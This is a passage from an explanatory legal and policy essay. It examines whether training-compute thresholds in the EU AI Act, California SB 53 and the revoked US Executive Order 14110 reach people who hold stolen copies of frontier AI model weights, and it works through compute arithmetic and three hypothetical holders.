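# Training-compute reporting thresholds and frontier AI models acquired by theft

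## Training compute, copied weights and a worked case

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a law on artificial intelligence (AI) applies. The threshold refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as did the 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Depending on the law, a company whose model exceeds the threshold must notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft or report serious incidents.

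Legislators wrote these rules for companies that build their own models. But a finished model is a computer file, and someone who steals a copy gets its abilities without performing any of the training operations that the laws count. Whether a law applies to the thief depends on whom it regulates and which act triggers its duties.

### What a copy contains

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a fixed structure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as an iterative process that exposes a model to data and adapts its weights. For a language model, the data is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions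 of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned.

The long first training run is called pre-training. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected data that adjusts the existing weights, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning takes around 1% of the pre-training compute in most cases. Running a model is called inference. The weights stay fixed while the model takes in text and produces new tokens one at a time.

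So a person who has the weights, the code that describes their arrangement and enough chips can get the same use from the model as the original developer. They don't need the training data, the abandoned experiments or the giant cluster of chips that went into producing the weights. Heim and Koessler distinguish the "model", meaning weights and source code, from the "system", meaning everything built around it, such as the interface through which customers send requests. A thief who takes the model leaves behind the system, including any filters and monitoring that the original developer runs on its service.

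### The arithmetic of training and running

A simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the individual weights) and D the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from counting the operations for one token. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

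European regulators use the same formula. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies it as the EU's "architecture-based" method, and adds that for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for any given token, N should cover only the active ones. The EU's other method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The last factor is hard to estimate. For the largest Thomson model, a measured value gave about 2.2 times as much compute as a flat assumption of 30% would have. The difference did not matter, because the total, 4.6×10^23 FLOP, was less than a twentieth of the EU threshold, but it shows how imprecise these estimates can be.

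Now take a hypothetical model with 5×10^11 parameters (500 billion), all of them active, and suppose that its developer trained it on 10^14 tokens. Then

C ≈ 6 × (5×10^11) × 10^14 = 3×10^26 FLOP.

This is thirty times the EU threshold and three times the American ones. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, the run would occupy about 30,000 such chips for a year. In practice it would need more, because no cluster works at full speed throughout. In 2024, Heim and Koessler assumed rental prices of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, at which renting the chips alone would cost roughly $210 million.

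Running the model needs only the forward pass, so each token costs about 2N operations, here 10^12. Suppose that someone with a stolen copy generates a trillion tokens, about as much text as seven million books. The bill is

2 × (5×10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP,

one three-hundredth of what the training took. A hundred A100s could do it in a year at full speed, or a few hundred at more realistic rates. (The formulas are approximations; very long inputs, in particular, push the running cost up.)

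None of those 10^24 operations is training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference (the running of models), compares the EU threshold with the one in the revoked US order and finds that neither addresses inference. Even if a regulator counted inference as training, this copy would take a long time to reach either threshold, because its holder would need to generate ten trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and a hundred trillion to reach 10^26.

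### Three holders of the same model

From here on, the *original developer* is the company that trained this model, *exfiltration* is the unauthorised copying of the weights from that company's systems, and a *holder* is anyone with a working copy, however obtained. Three holders recur throughout.

One is a foreign intelligence service. It runs the model on its own machines for its own staff, and offers it to nobody.

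Another is a foreign company that sells online access to the model to customers in the EU and California. It may or may not tell them whose model they are using.

The last is a US company that obtained a copy after the weights leaked, without breaking into anything itself. It sells nothing, and its engineers use the model in-house to write software and analyse documents.

The three holders differ in whether they put the model on a market, whether a regulator can reach them, and whether they took the weights or only received them. A legal duty might depend on any of these differences. All three have a model that took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, but none of them has trained a model.

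### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford while the US order was still in force, defended a method that regulators had adopted faster than scholars had examined it. Their argument rests on a chain of correlations. More training compute goes with smaller prediction errors, a regularity known as the scaling laws, and smaller errors tend to go with better performance on real tasks. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong objectives, and more people come to rely on them. Each correlation is loose, and Heim and Koessler grant that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

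The proxy is useful to regulators because a developer can calculate 6ND before training begins. The developer has to settle N and D to book the chips, so duties can start before the model exists. The EU's notification rule uses this early knowledge. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. A risk assessment or a test of the model's abilities can't trigger notification that early, because it needs a model to work on.

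In principle, outsiders can check the figure too. A firm that rents out chips knows how many a customer is using and for how long, so it can confirm a declared total without seeing the customer's data or design. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a related case for governing AI through its hardware, arguing that computing power is detectable and quantifiable, that governments can exclude people from it, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

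Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is also hard to dodge, because with a given design and training method, less compute means a weaker model. A benchmark threshold would be easier to avoid, since a developer could tune its score to stay out of scope and lose little by it. Compute also tracks spending. They estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chips and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms and applies to companies that can afford compliance staff.

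### Hooker's criticism and the reply

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes that line and her conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and gives some of the reasons. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Developers can distil a large model into a smaller one by training the smaller one on the large one's outputs. A model can also perform far better with no extra training if it gets more computing time to reason when it is used.

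Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism misunderstands the purpose of a compute threshold, which they describe as an initial filter. It identifies models that deserve a closer look, and capability tests then determine which precautions the developer must take. They compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create, although the user count is not meant to measure those risks. They accept that progress in algorithms will make a fixed threshold less effective, recommend that governments update it, and expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

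The reply to Hooker's general conclusion seems fairly strong, because no other measure costs as little to use or is available as early.

It holds up as a defence of a first filter, but the forecast of gradual change has proved less accurate. Until 2025, each new GPT model from OpenAI had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 broke the pattern. The same article quotes Josh You, an analyst at the research institute Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought its large GPT-4.5 model was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. This is one analyst's reading of one company, but it is the kind of case Hooker had in mind.

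*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) extends the point about running time, arguing that a model below the threshold might match one above it if given enough computing power during use. The gains from extra running time level off, however, unless researchers find ways to use it. Adding running time to the legal count would not be a simple fix, because the total would then depend on what each user does with the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, gives an example of risk below the threshold. DeepSeek's models at the time fell short of 10^26, yet US government testers found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

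### What copying does to the case for thresholds

Hooker argues that a training-compute figure can be a poor guide to a model. Theft causes a different problem, because the figure may be an accurate guide to the model and still give a regulator no information about who has it. *Beyond Training* lists four ways, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier abilities while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing ones, expanding a model, and using more compute to run it. All four are things a developer does, and the list does not include theft.

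Training compute still correlates with capability after a model is copied, so a figure of 3×10^26 FLOP is as good a guide to what the stolen copy can do as it was for the original.

Regulators lose the early warning when a model is stolen, because the holder has no training run to plan. The original developer planned its run for months, and a regulator could have learned of it at any point. At two bytes per weight, the model in the worked case is a file of about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

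Outside checks do not help much either. A training run that fills tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide from whoever owns them. The stolen copy fits into the memory of about sixteen 80-gigabyte A100s, and even the trillion-token workload needs only a few hundred chips for a year, which looks like ordinary use by a medium-sized customer. An inspector who found the file could count its parameters, but the file does not record the number of training tokens, D. The inspector therefore could not calculate 6ND until someone matched the weights to a known model or the original developer supplied its records. Estimates from public information are rough. Epoch AI, which keeps the main public database of training runs, treats its "confident" figures as accurate within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. An estimate ten times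 too low would put this model at 3×10^25, below both American thresholds.

Heim and Koessler are right that a developer cannot dodge a threshold by cutting its training compute and still keep the same abilities, but this argument fails for a thief, who gets those abilities without using any training compute. The threshold was also meant to single out the richest companies, but it does not identify who can afford to run a stolen copy. At the 2024 prices used above, running the model for a trillion tokens costs about $700,000 in chip time, or a few times that at realistic efficiency, compared with $210 million for training.

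Heim and Koessler mention theft only in passing, as something to prevent. A developer that knows in advance how large its training run will be can put strong security in place before training starts. This is a real benefit, but it is limited to what the original developer can do.

### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The list stops around the middle of 2025, so the current number is at least 33. Two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for xAI's Grok-3, 4.6×10^26, is fairly firm. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5×10^26, is speculative, and Epoch gives a range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26. A later Epoch AI summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26, and estimates that frontier training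 compute grows roughly fivefold a year. If that pace has held, the largest runs of 2026 are past 10^27, and the model in the worked case is no longer at the frontier.

The closest thing to a count of models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 is a projection. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one.

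In April 2025, Kumar and Manning estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that there were about 30 models above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26. They forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 (median 165) and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (median 81). They warned that growth on this scale could strain regulators who keep a fixed threshold.

All these figures count models, so a stolen copy does not add to them. Epoch's projection counts distinct training runs and leaves out later versions built on the same run. A regulator with a list of every model above 10^26 FLOP would still not know how many people have copies.

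### The three main laws

The EU Act is the only one of the three that a regulator enforces across a continental market. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and by the end of that month it had sent its first formal requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. According to the National Law Review's summary, California's SB 53 applies to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above its threshold, and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenues over $500 million. New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing its law.

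| Law | Compute threshold | Regulated person | Regulated act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption of systemic risk) | Provider | Placing a general-purpose model on the Union market | In force; enforceable by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations | Company developing, or planning to develop, such a model | Developing the model | Revoked |
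| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developer | Training the model, or beginning to | In force |

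## The EU AI Act and a seller who did not train the model

Article 51 of the EU AI Act defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" by the models' own properties. Articles 52 to 55 place duties on the providers of these models, and a person or company counts as a provider only if they have done certain things. A stolen copy of a frontier model easily falls into the Article 51 class, but it is far less clear that someone who sells the copy is a provider.

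### The copy keeps its classification

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to belong to the systemic-risk class, when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The presumption applies regardless of who trained the model or who now has the file. Training the model in the worked case took 3×10^26 FLOP, so the presumption applies to every copy of it.

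The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support this reading. They explain how the Commission interprets the rules and will enforce them, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer who builds on existing weights must count the compute that trained those weights towards the new model's total. A developer who distils a large model into a smaller one, using the large model's outputs, may leave out the compute that trained the large one.

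A holder or an inspector doesn't need the original developer's records to see that this model is probably over the line. It has 5×10^11 parameters, so by the 6ND formula it crosses the EU threshold once D exceeds

10^25 ÷ (6 × 5×10^11) ≈ 3.3×10^12 tokens,

or about seven tokens per parameter. A developer of a modern model this size would be unlikely to stop so early. The exact total stays unknown, but Article 51 needs only the comparison. (The inference is weaker for a mixture-of-experts model, where only the active parameters count.)

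### The definition of a provider

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person, public authority or other body that "develops" a general-purpose AI model or has one "developed", and "places it on the market" under "its own name or trademark", whether or not it charges for the model. Placing on the market means "the first making available" of a model on the Union market. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free.

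If a foreign company sells customers in Paris subscriptions for online access to the stolen model, that is plainly a commercial activity on the Union market. The definition does not require a supplier to own what it supplies or to have a licence for it. Being foreign does not exempt the company either, because Article 2 covers providers "irrespective of whether" they are inside the Union. It is less certain whether the company developed the model, whether its sale is the first, and in some cases whether it sells under its own name.

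### Does copying count as developing?

Article 3 defines some seventy terms but not "develop". In ordinary English, to develop a model is to make it. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include later work by or on behalf of the provider, and a thief has done none of this work.

The words "has developed" don't make the seller a provider either, because they cover a client who commissions a model. In the guidelines' example, actor B develops a model on behalf of actor A, who places it on the market and is therefore the provider. The original developer of a stolen model did not build it on behalf of the person who later stole it. In another example, a developer uploads its model to a repository that someone else hosts, and the developer is still the provider. Judging by these examples, passing on a copy of another company's model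 does not make someone its developer.

The Commission's treatment of companies that modify a model supports the same conclusion. It regards a downstream modifier as a provider only if the change is significant, and its guide is whether the further training used more than a third of the original training compute. If a customer who retrains a model lightly is not a provider, someone who copies it and changes nothing can hardly be one. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, likewise treats downstream companies as providers of AI systems only, unless they substantially modify the model.

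There is a respectable argument for reading "develops" broadly enough to include whoever turns a file of weights into a commercial product. The modifier rule makes sense because an original provider has already assessed the model's risks. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider when the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change in risk that the modification causes. With a stolen, unreleased model, there may be no such provider and no assessment that EU regulators have seen, so a court that cared most about the Act's purpose could adopt the broad reading. But that reading would strain the word considerably and fit poorly with the modifier rule, under which a good deal of technical work on a model is not enough to make someone a provider.

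### Is the thief's sale the first?

Suppose the original developer already sells the model in the EU. If "a general-purpose AI model" means the model in the abstract, the developer has already placed it on the market, and nobody can do so again. The thief's sale is then only a further making available, which triggers no duties for model providers. The guidelines favour this reading because they define a model broadly, treating it as the same model throughout its development, availability and use.

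EU product law, however, normally treats each individual item as having its own first sale, so the ten-thousandth toaster of a given design reaches the market separately from the first. On this approach, a stolen copy that never passed through the developer's sales channels is first sold when the thief sells it. The European Commission says that the Blue Guide, its general handbook on product rules, should inform the meaning of "placing on the market", which gives the argument some support. But the approach is harder to apply to model weights. If every copy counted separately, every download would be a new placing on the market, and it would be unclear how many models a company had placed there if it served one model from ten data centres.

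The guidelines are ambiguous here. Their examples include a model made available "for the first time" through an API (a connection through which other software uses the model), as a download, through a cloud service or inside a chatbot. The phrase could mean the first time in that form or the first time in any form. The second reading, which treats the model as a single thing, seems to fit the rest of the document better, but no court has ruled on the question.

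If the original developer never released the model in the EU, the thief's sale is the first release there on any reading. Oddly, this makes the seller of a stolen secret model closer to being a provider than the seller of a stolen copy of a popular one.

### Selling under one's own name

Under the usual rule in EU product law, an importer or distributor that markets a product under its own name takes on the manufacturer's duties. If that rule applied to models, the foreign seller would become a provider as soon as it put its brand on the service.

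The AI Act contains such a rule, but only for high-risk AI systems, meaning AI used in sensitive fields such as recruitment or built into certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, "any distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party" that puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes the system's provider. "Other third-party" is wide enough to include a thief. The Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. Its definitions of importer and distributor also cover AI systems but not models, so it defines no separate role for a company that brings someone else's model into the Union.

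Article 25's rule for rebranders probably does not extend to models. Lawmakers knew how to make a rebrander responsible and did so for only one category, which suggests that they meant to leave models out. The guidelines cite the Blue Guide for the meaning of placing on the market and for the idea that an overhauled product may count as new, but they do not borrow the own-name rule. A regulator might still argue that Article 25 expresses a general principle of product law, which should fill the gap for models.

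Article 25 also shows how little lawmakers thought about theft. They wrote the whole Act as if models move from one company to another by agreement. The original provider of a rebranded high-risk system must "closely cooperate" with the new provider, hand over technical documentation and explain known weaknesses. Taken literally, this would require the victim of a theft to help the thief. A related definition treats a downstream provider as one that integrates its own model or a model from another entity "based on contractual relations".

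If the foreign company advertises access to the original model under the original brand, it is arguably not supplying the model under "its own name or trademark". This would weaken the case for treating the company as a provider, whether it is honest about the model's origin or sells an outright counterfeit. The Commission could answer that the service as a whole carries the company's name, which would be true of most online services.

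### Models that enter the EU through another company

The strongest basis for holding the seller responsible is in paragraphs 57 to 59 of the guidelines, which deal with chains of companies. In these paragraphs, an *upstream actor* develops a model or has it developed, and a *downstream actor* builds it into an AI system, such as a chatbot.

Under paragraph 57, an upstream actor that makes the model available to a downstream actor on the Union market is the model's provider. The downstream actor may have duties for the system it builds. Paragraph 58 covers an upstream actor that supplies the model outside the Union to someone who then sells a system in the Union. The European Commission treats the model as placed on the Union market once the system arrives there, reasoning that all general-purpose models used in the Union should comply with the Act. The upstream actor is again the provider.

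Under an exception in paragraph 59, the downstream actor that brings the system into the Union becomes the provider of the model if the upstream actor has excluded distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way".

This rule matters for theft because it can make someone a provider even if they neither trained the model nor commissioned it. A literal reading of Article 3(3) gives no obvious basis for that. The Commission has evidently decided that someone should be responsible for any model in use on the Union market, and that if the developer has stayed out of that market, it should be the company that brought the model in.

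Paragraph 58 fits theft imperfectly, however. It begins with an upstream actor that "makes the model available" to the downstream actor, and a developer whose weights someone has copied has supplied nothing to anyone. It also calls for a clear and unequivocal exclusion, and a developer that never released its model may have published no terms that could contain one. One can reply that refusing to supply anybody excludes the EU more firmly than a licence clause does. That reply is persuasive as policy, and the Commission could well adopt it, but it relies on an analogy to a non-binding rule that itself goes further than the statute's wording.

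The exception has two further gaps. First, it covers a downstream actor that integrates the model into a system. A chatbot clearly qualifies, but a seller that offers only an API might argue that it supplies a model and not a system. It would be strange if the more direct form of sale escaped, and a regulator would surely say so. The second gap is larger. If the developer sells in the EU, it has not excluded the EU market, so the exception never applies, and by the logic of paragraph 57 the developer is already the model's provider. The thief would be responsible for its chatbot, but the only company responsible for the model would be the victim, which cannot test, update or withdraw the stolen copy.

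### Notification by someone who planned no training

If the seller is a provider, its first duty is to notify the Commission under Article 52. Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate its total training compute to within 30% before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to report it to two significant figures, with a description of the method. In the worked case, the original developer would report 3.0×10^26 FLOP months before the model existed.

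A thief cannot follow this procedure. The model met the threshold before the thief had it, so the two weeks "after that requirement is met" may have expired long ago. The sensible reading is that the period starts when a person becomes a provider. The European Commission set some precedent for this by giving developers that had already trained a qualifying model two weeks from 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply. The thief would also have to guess the number of training tokens, and would be unlikely to get within 30%.

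A thief would have more trouble with Article 53, which requires technical documentation of how the model was trained and tested, a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training content. Unless the thief also took the developer's files, it could not write the documentation or the summary. The guidelines give some relief where information about training data is no longer available, but only for models that were on the market before August 2025. Article 54 requires providers outside the Union to appoint a representative in the Union before they start selling. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

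So a thief that counted as a provider would be in breach from its first sale. This would help the regulator, because the breach would justify action without proof that the model was dangerous. People often break the law in ways that make compliance impossible, which is a reply to anyone defending the thief who might argue that an immediate breach is evidence that the Act does not apply.

### Free release of stolen weights

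Some thieves may publish the weights instead of selling them. Article 3(10) expressly covers supply free of charge, and the guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as a way of placing it on the market. However, the supply must be part of a commercial activity. A company that posts stolen weights to attract customers or embarrass a competitor might meet that requirement. An activist, a disgruntled employee or an anonymous criminal who shares a file probably does not, and has not developed the model in any case.

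The Act's open-source exemptions would not protect the person who posts the stolen file. They exempt a provider from parts of Articles 53 and 54 if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence, but they do not cover systemic-risk models. A thief also could not meet the licence condition, because the European Commission understands a licence as using copyright to grant permissions, and the thief has no rights to grant.

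A leak therefore leaves the model freely available in the Union with no obvious provider. Companies that build products on it would face the arguments about paragraph 59, which become more complicated if the companies honestly believe the release was lawful.

### Internal use and national security

The foreign intelligence service and the US company with the leaked copy have no customers for the model, so the main question for them is whether using a model can count as placing it on the market.

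Using a model only inside a company can sometimes count as placing it on the market. The last example in paragraph 53 of the guidelines is a model used for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or for processes that affect people's rights in the Union. A bank that used an in-house model to make loan decisions for European customers would be an example. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts purely internal uses that do neither. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

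That addition probably doesn't cover a holder who merely runs a frontier model in-house, though it might appear to. The recital removes an exemption from the provider's duties, and someone who is not a provider doesn't need an exemption. It also refers to a provider using its "own model", which describes a stolen one poorly. A court can use a recital to help interpret an article, but the recital cannot make up for the fact that the holder neither developed the model nor placed it on the Union market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, summarizes the Act as regulating only models on the EU market.

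The US company writes software and analyses documents in the United States and sells nothing. It has no duties as a model provider, and this conclusion is secure as long as its work stays outside the Union. If it opened an office in Dublin and used the model to screen job applicants there, it would affect people's rights in the Union and meet the example in paragraph 53. It still would not have developed the model, but it would be a *deployer*, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and would have the duties that follow from using a high-risk system.

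The intelligence service would most obviously look to the national security exclusion in Article 2(3), whose current text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. The exclusion covers "AI systems" used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of entity uses them, but does not mention models. The same article's exclusions for scientific research and for work before market release mention "AI systems or AI models", so the omission could be deliberate.

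The wording of the national security exclusion makes little difference here, because the service runs the model only for its own staff and so has placed nothing on the Union market. The wording would matter if the service set up a front company to sell access in Europe. A public authority can be a provider under Article 3(3), and selling access to the public is not exclusively for national security, so the front company would be in the same position as the foreign seller.

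### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also put a model in the systemic-risk class on its own initiative, or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Article 52(1), as the Commission reproduces it, also lets it designate a systemic-risk model "of which it has not been notified".

This power is useful when nobody can establish how much compute went into a stolen copy, because the Commission can rely on what the model does instead. It could test a suspicious chatbot, find that it performs like a frontier model, and designate the model behind it. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2025, a year longer than it has had the power to fine.

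But designation classifies a model without making anyone a provider, and a stolen copy of the model in the worked case already belongs to the class. The duties that follow designation begin when the provider learns of the decision or, if the provider had failed to notify the Commission, when the model met the condition. Either way, the Commission needs a provider to address the decision to. It could designate a model that has been circulating on file-sharing sites and have no one to inform.

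A seller that did count as a provider could contest its model's classification, because the threshold creates only a presumption and a provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission accepts that this standard rises as models improve. Someone selling a copy stolen two or three years ago might therefore have a reasonable case, but the seller would bear the burden of proof, and its duties would continue while the Commission considered the evidence.

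### Duties for the system built on the model

The foreign seller is still partly subject to the Act, because the definition of a provider also covers those who develop AI systems. The chatbot is an AI system, and the company developed it even if it stole the most valuable component, so the company is fairly clearly the chatbot's provider.

The resulting duties depend on how the chatbot is used. Some practices, such as harmful manipulation, are illegal for any system. Under Article 50, users must be told they are dealing with a machine, and providers must make AI-generated content detectable. Most of these transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the heavier requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in listed sensitive fields and from 2 August 2028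 for AI in regulated products. Most systems face no requirements. The European Commission's FAQ cites an estimate from the time of its original proposal that this would be true of 85% of AI systems.

None of these rules depends on training compute, so the seller cannot avoid them by arguing that it did not train the model. They also have little to do with the reasons for a compute threshold. A seller can inform every user that its chatbot is a machine while running a model that nobody has tested for its ability to help with a cyberattack.

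The theft also affects who supervises the chatbot. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that amendments in 2026 gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for systems built on general-purpose models when the same provider or corporate group developed both the model and the system. In a theft, different companies developed them, so the chatbot would ordinarily fall to national authorities, even though the expertise on frontier models is at the AI Office.

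### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

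The percentage exceeds the fixed amount only when turnover is above €500 million. The maximum fine for a small company that sells access to stolen weights is therefore €15 million, well under a tenth of the roughly $210 million in chip rental that the training run would have cost at 2024 prices. A company without staff or assets in Europe might not pay at all. An order to withdraw the model could hurt the company more than a fine if the Commission can persuade European payment firms, app stores and business customers to stop dealing with it.

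The Commission would first have to find the seller. Companies that build on a model can file complaints about its provider, and the scientific panel can raise an alert. The original developer's own report of the theft may be the best lead. Staff are scarce. Days before the enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people.

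These powers exist to enforce the obligations of model providers, so a seller that receives a request for information can reply that it is not a provider. The Commission could reject the reply and proceed, and the dispute over the wording of Article 3 would then go to the EU courts and probably last several years. Meanwhile, the seller could keep operating unless a court or another law stopped it.

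### What changed in 2026

The main amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mostly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that it neither suspended nor deferred the obligations for general-purpose models. The definitions of provider, placing on the market and making available are unchanged. The European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and lists no revised version.

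The threshold is also still 10^25 FLOP, despite a long campaign to change it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their own companies, and that the Commission could set one without new legislation. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that the Commission had still made no commitment by April, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

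This debate is mostly irrelevant to stolen models. Raising the threshold tenfold would still leave the model in the worked case above it, and no change to the threshold would alter the definition of a provider.

### Results for the three holders

The foreign seller needs two rows, because its position depends on whether the original developer already sells the model in the EU.

| Holder | Provider of the model? | How certain is this? | Other duties under the Act |
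|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service, own use | No | Settled by the text, since it supplies the model to nobody | None in practice |
| Foreign seller, model already on sale in the EU | Probably not | Interpretation: it did not develop the model, and its sale is probably not the first | Duties for its chatbot as an AI system |
| Foreign seller, model never released in the EU | Doubtful, but the Commission has an argument | Interpretation: its sale is the first, and paragraph 59 could apply by analogy | Duties for its chatbot as an AI system |
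| US company, in-house use outside the EU | No | Settled while it has no activity or effects in the Union | None, unless it uses a system or its output in the Union |

To hold the seller of an unreleased model responsible, the Commission could rely on the Act's purpose and on its own willingness to make an importer responsible when the developer has kept out of Europe. But the Act uses the verb "develops", which the guidelines can interpret but cannot remove. A court might accept a broad reading to let the Commission inspect a dangerous model or take it off the market. It would have more reason to hesitate over a fine, because a company should be able to tell from the law itself which conduct carries a penalty.

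## The 2023 US executive order and the rule proposed under it

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, also tied reporting to the verb "develop". It told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. The order instructed officials, so companies did not have to report anything until the Commerce Department acted on it. The department sent one compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule took effect.

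Neither the executive order nor the proposed rule would have covered an ordinary holder of stolen weights. Both contain a duty based on possession alone, but it applies to holders of large computing clusters, meaning sets of linked machines powerful enough to train a frontier model.

### Section 4.2 of the order

Subsection (a) deals with models and clusters in separate clauses. The clause on models covers "companies developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The clause on clusters covers a wider range of parties and actions, applying to companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale cluster.

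The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. The model in the worked case has 500 billion parameters and very probably meets the definition. If it does, so does every copy, because the definition doesn't depend on who has the model.

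Subsection (b) set thresholds for Commerce to use until it chose its own. A model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could together in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

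The model threshold depends on the compute used to train a model, regardless of who trained it, so a stolen copy of a model trained with 3×10^26 operations would meet it whoever held the copy. But subsection (b) only determines which models and clusters are covered. Subsection (a) determines who must report on them, and a person who copies a finished model has not developed it. Stealing a model in order to run it also does not demonstrate "an intent to develop" one.

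### Possession of weights as a reporting topic

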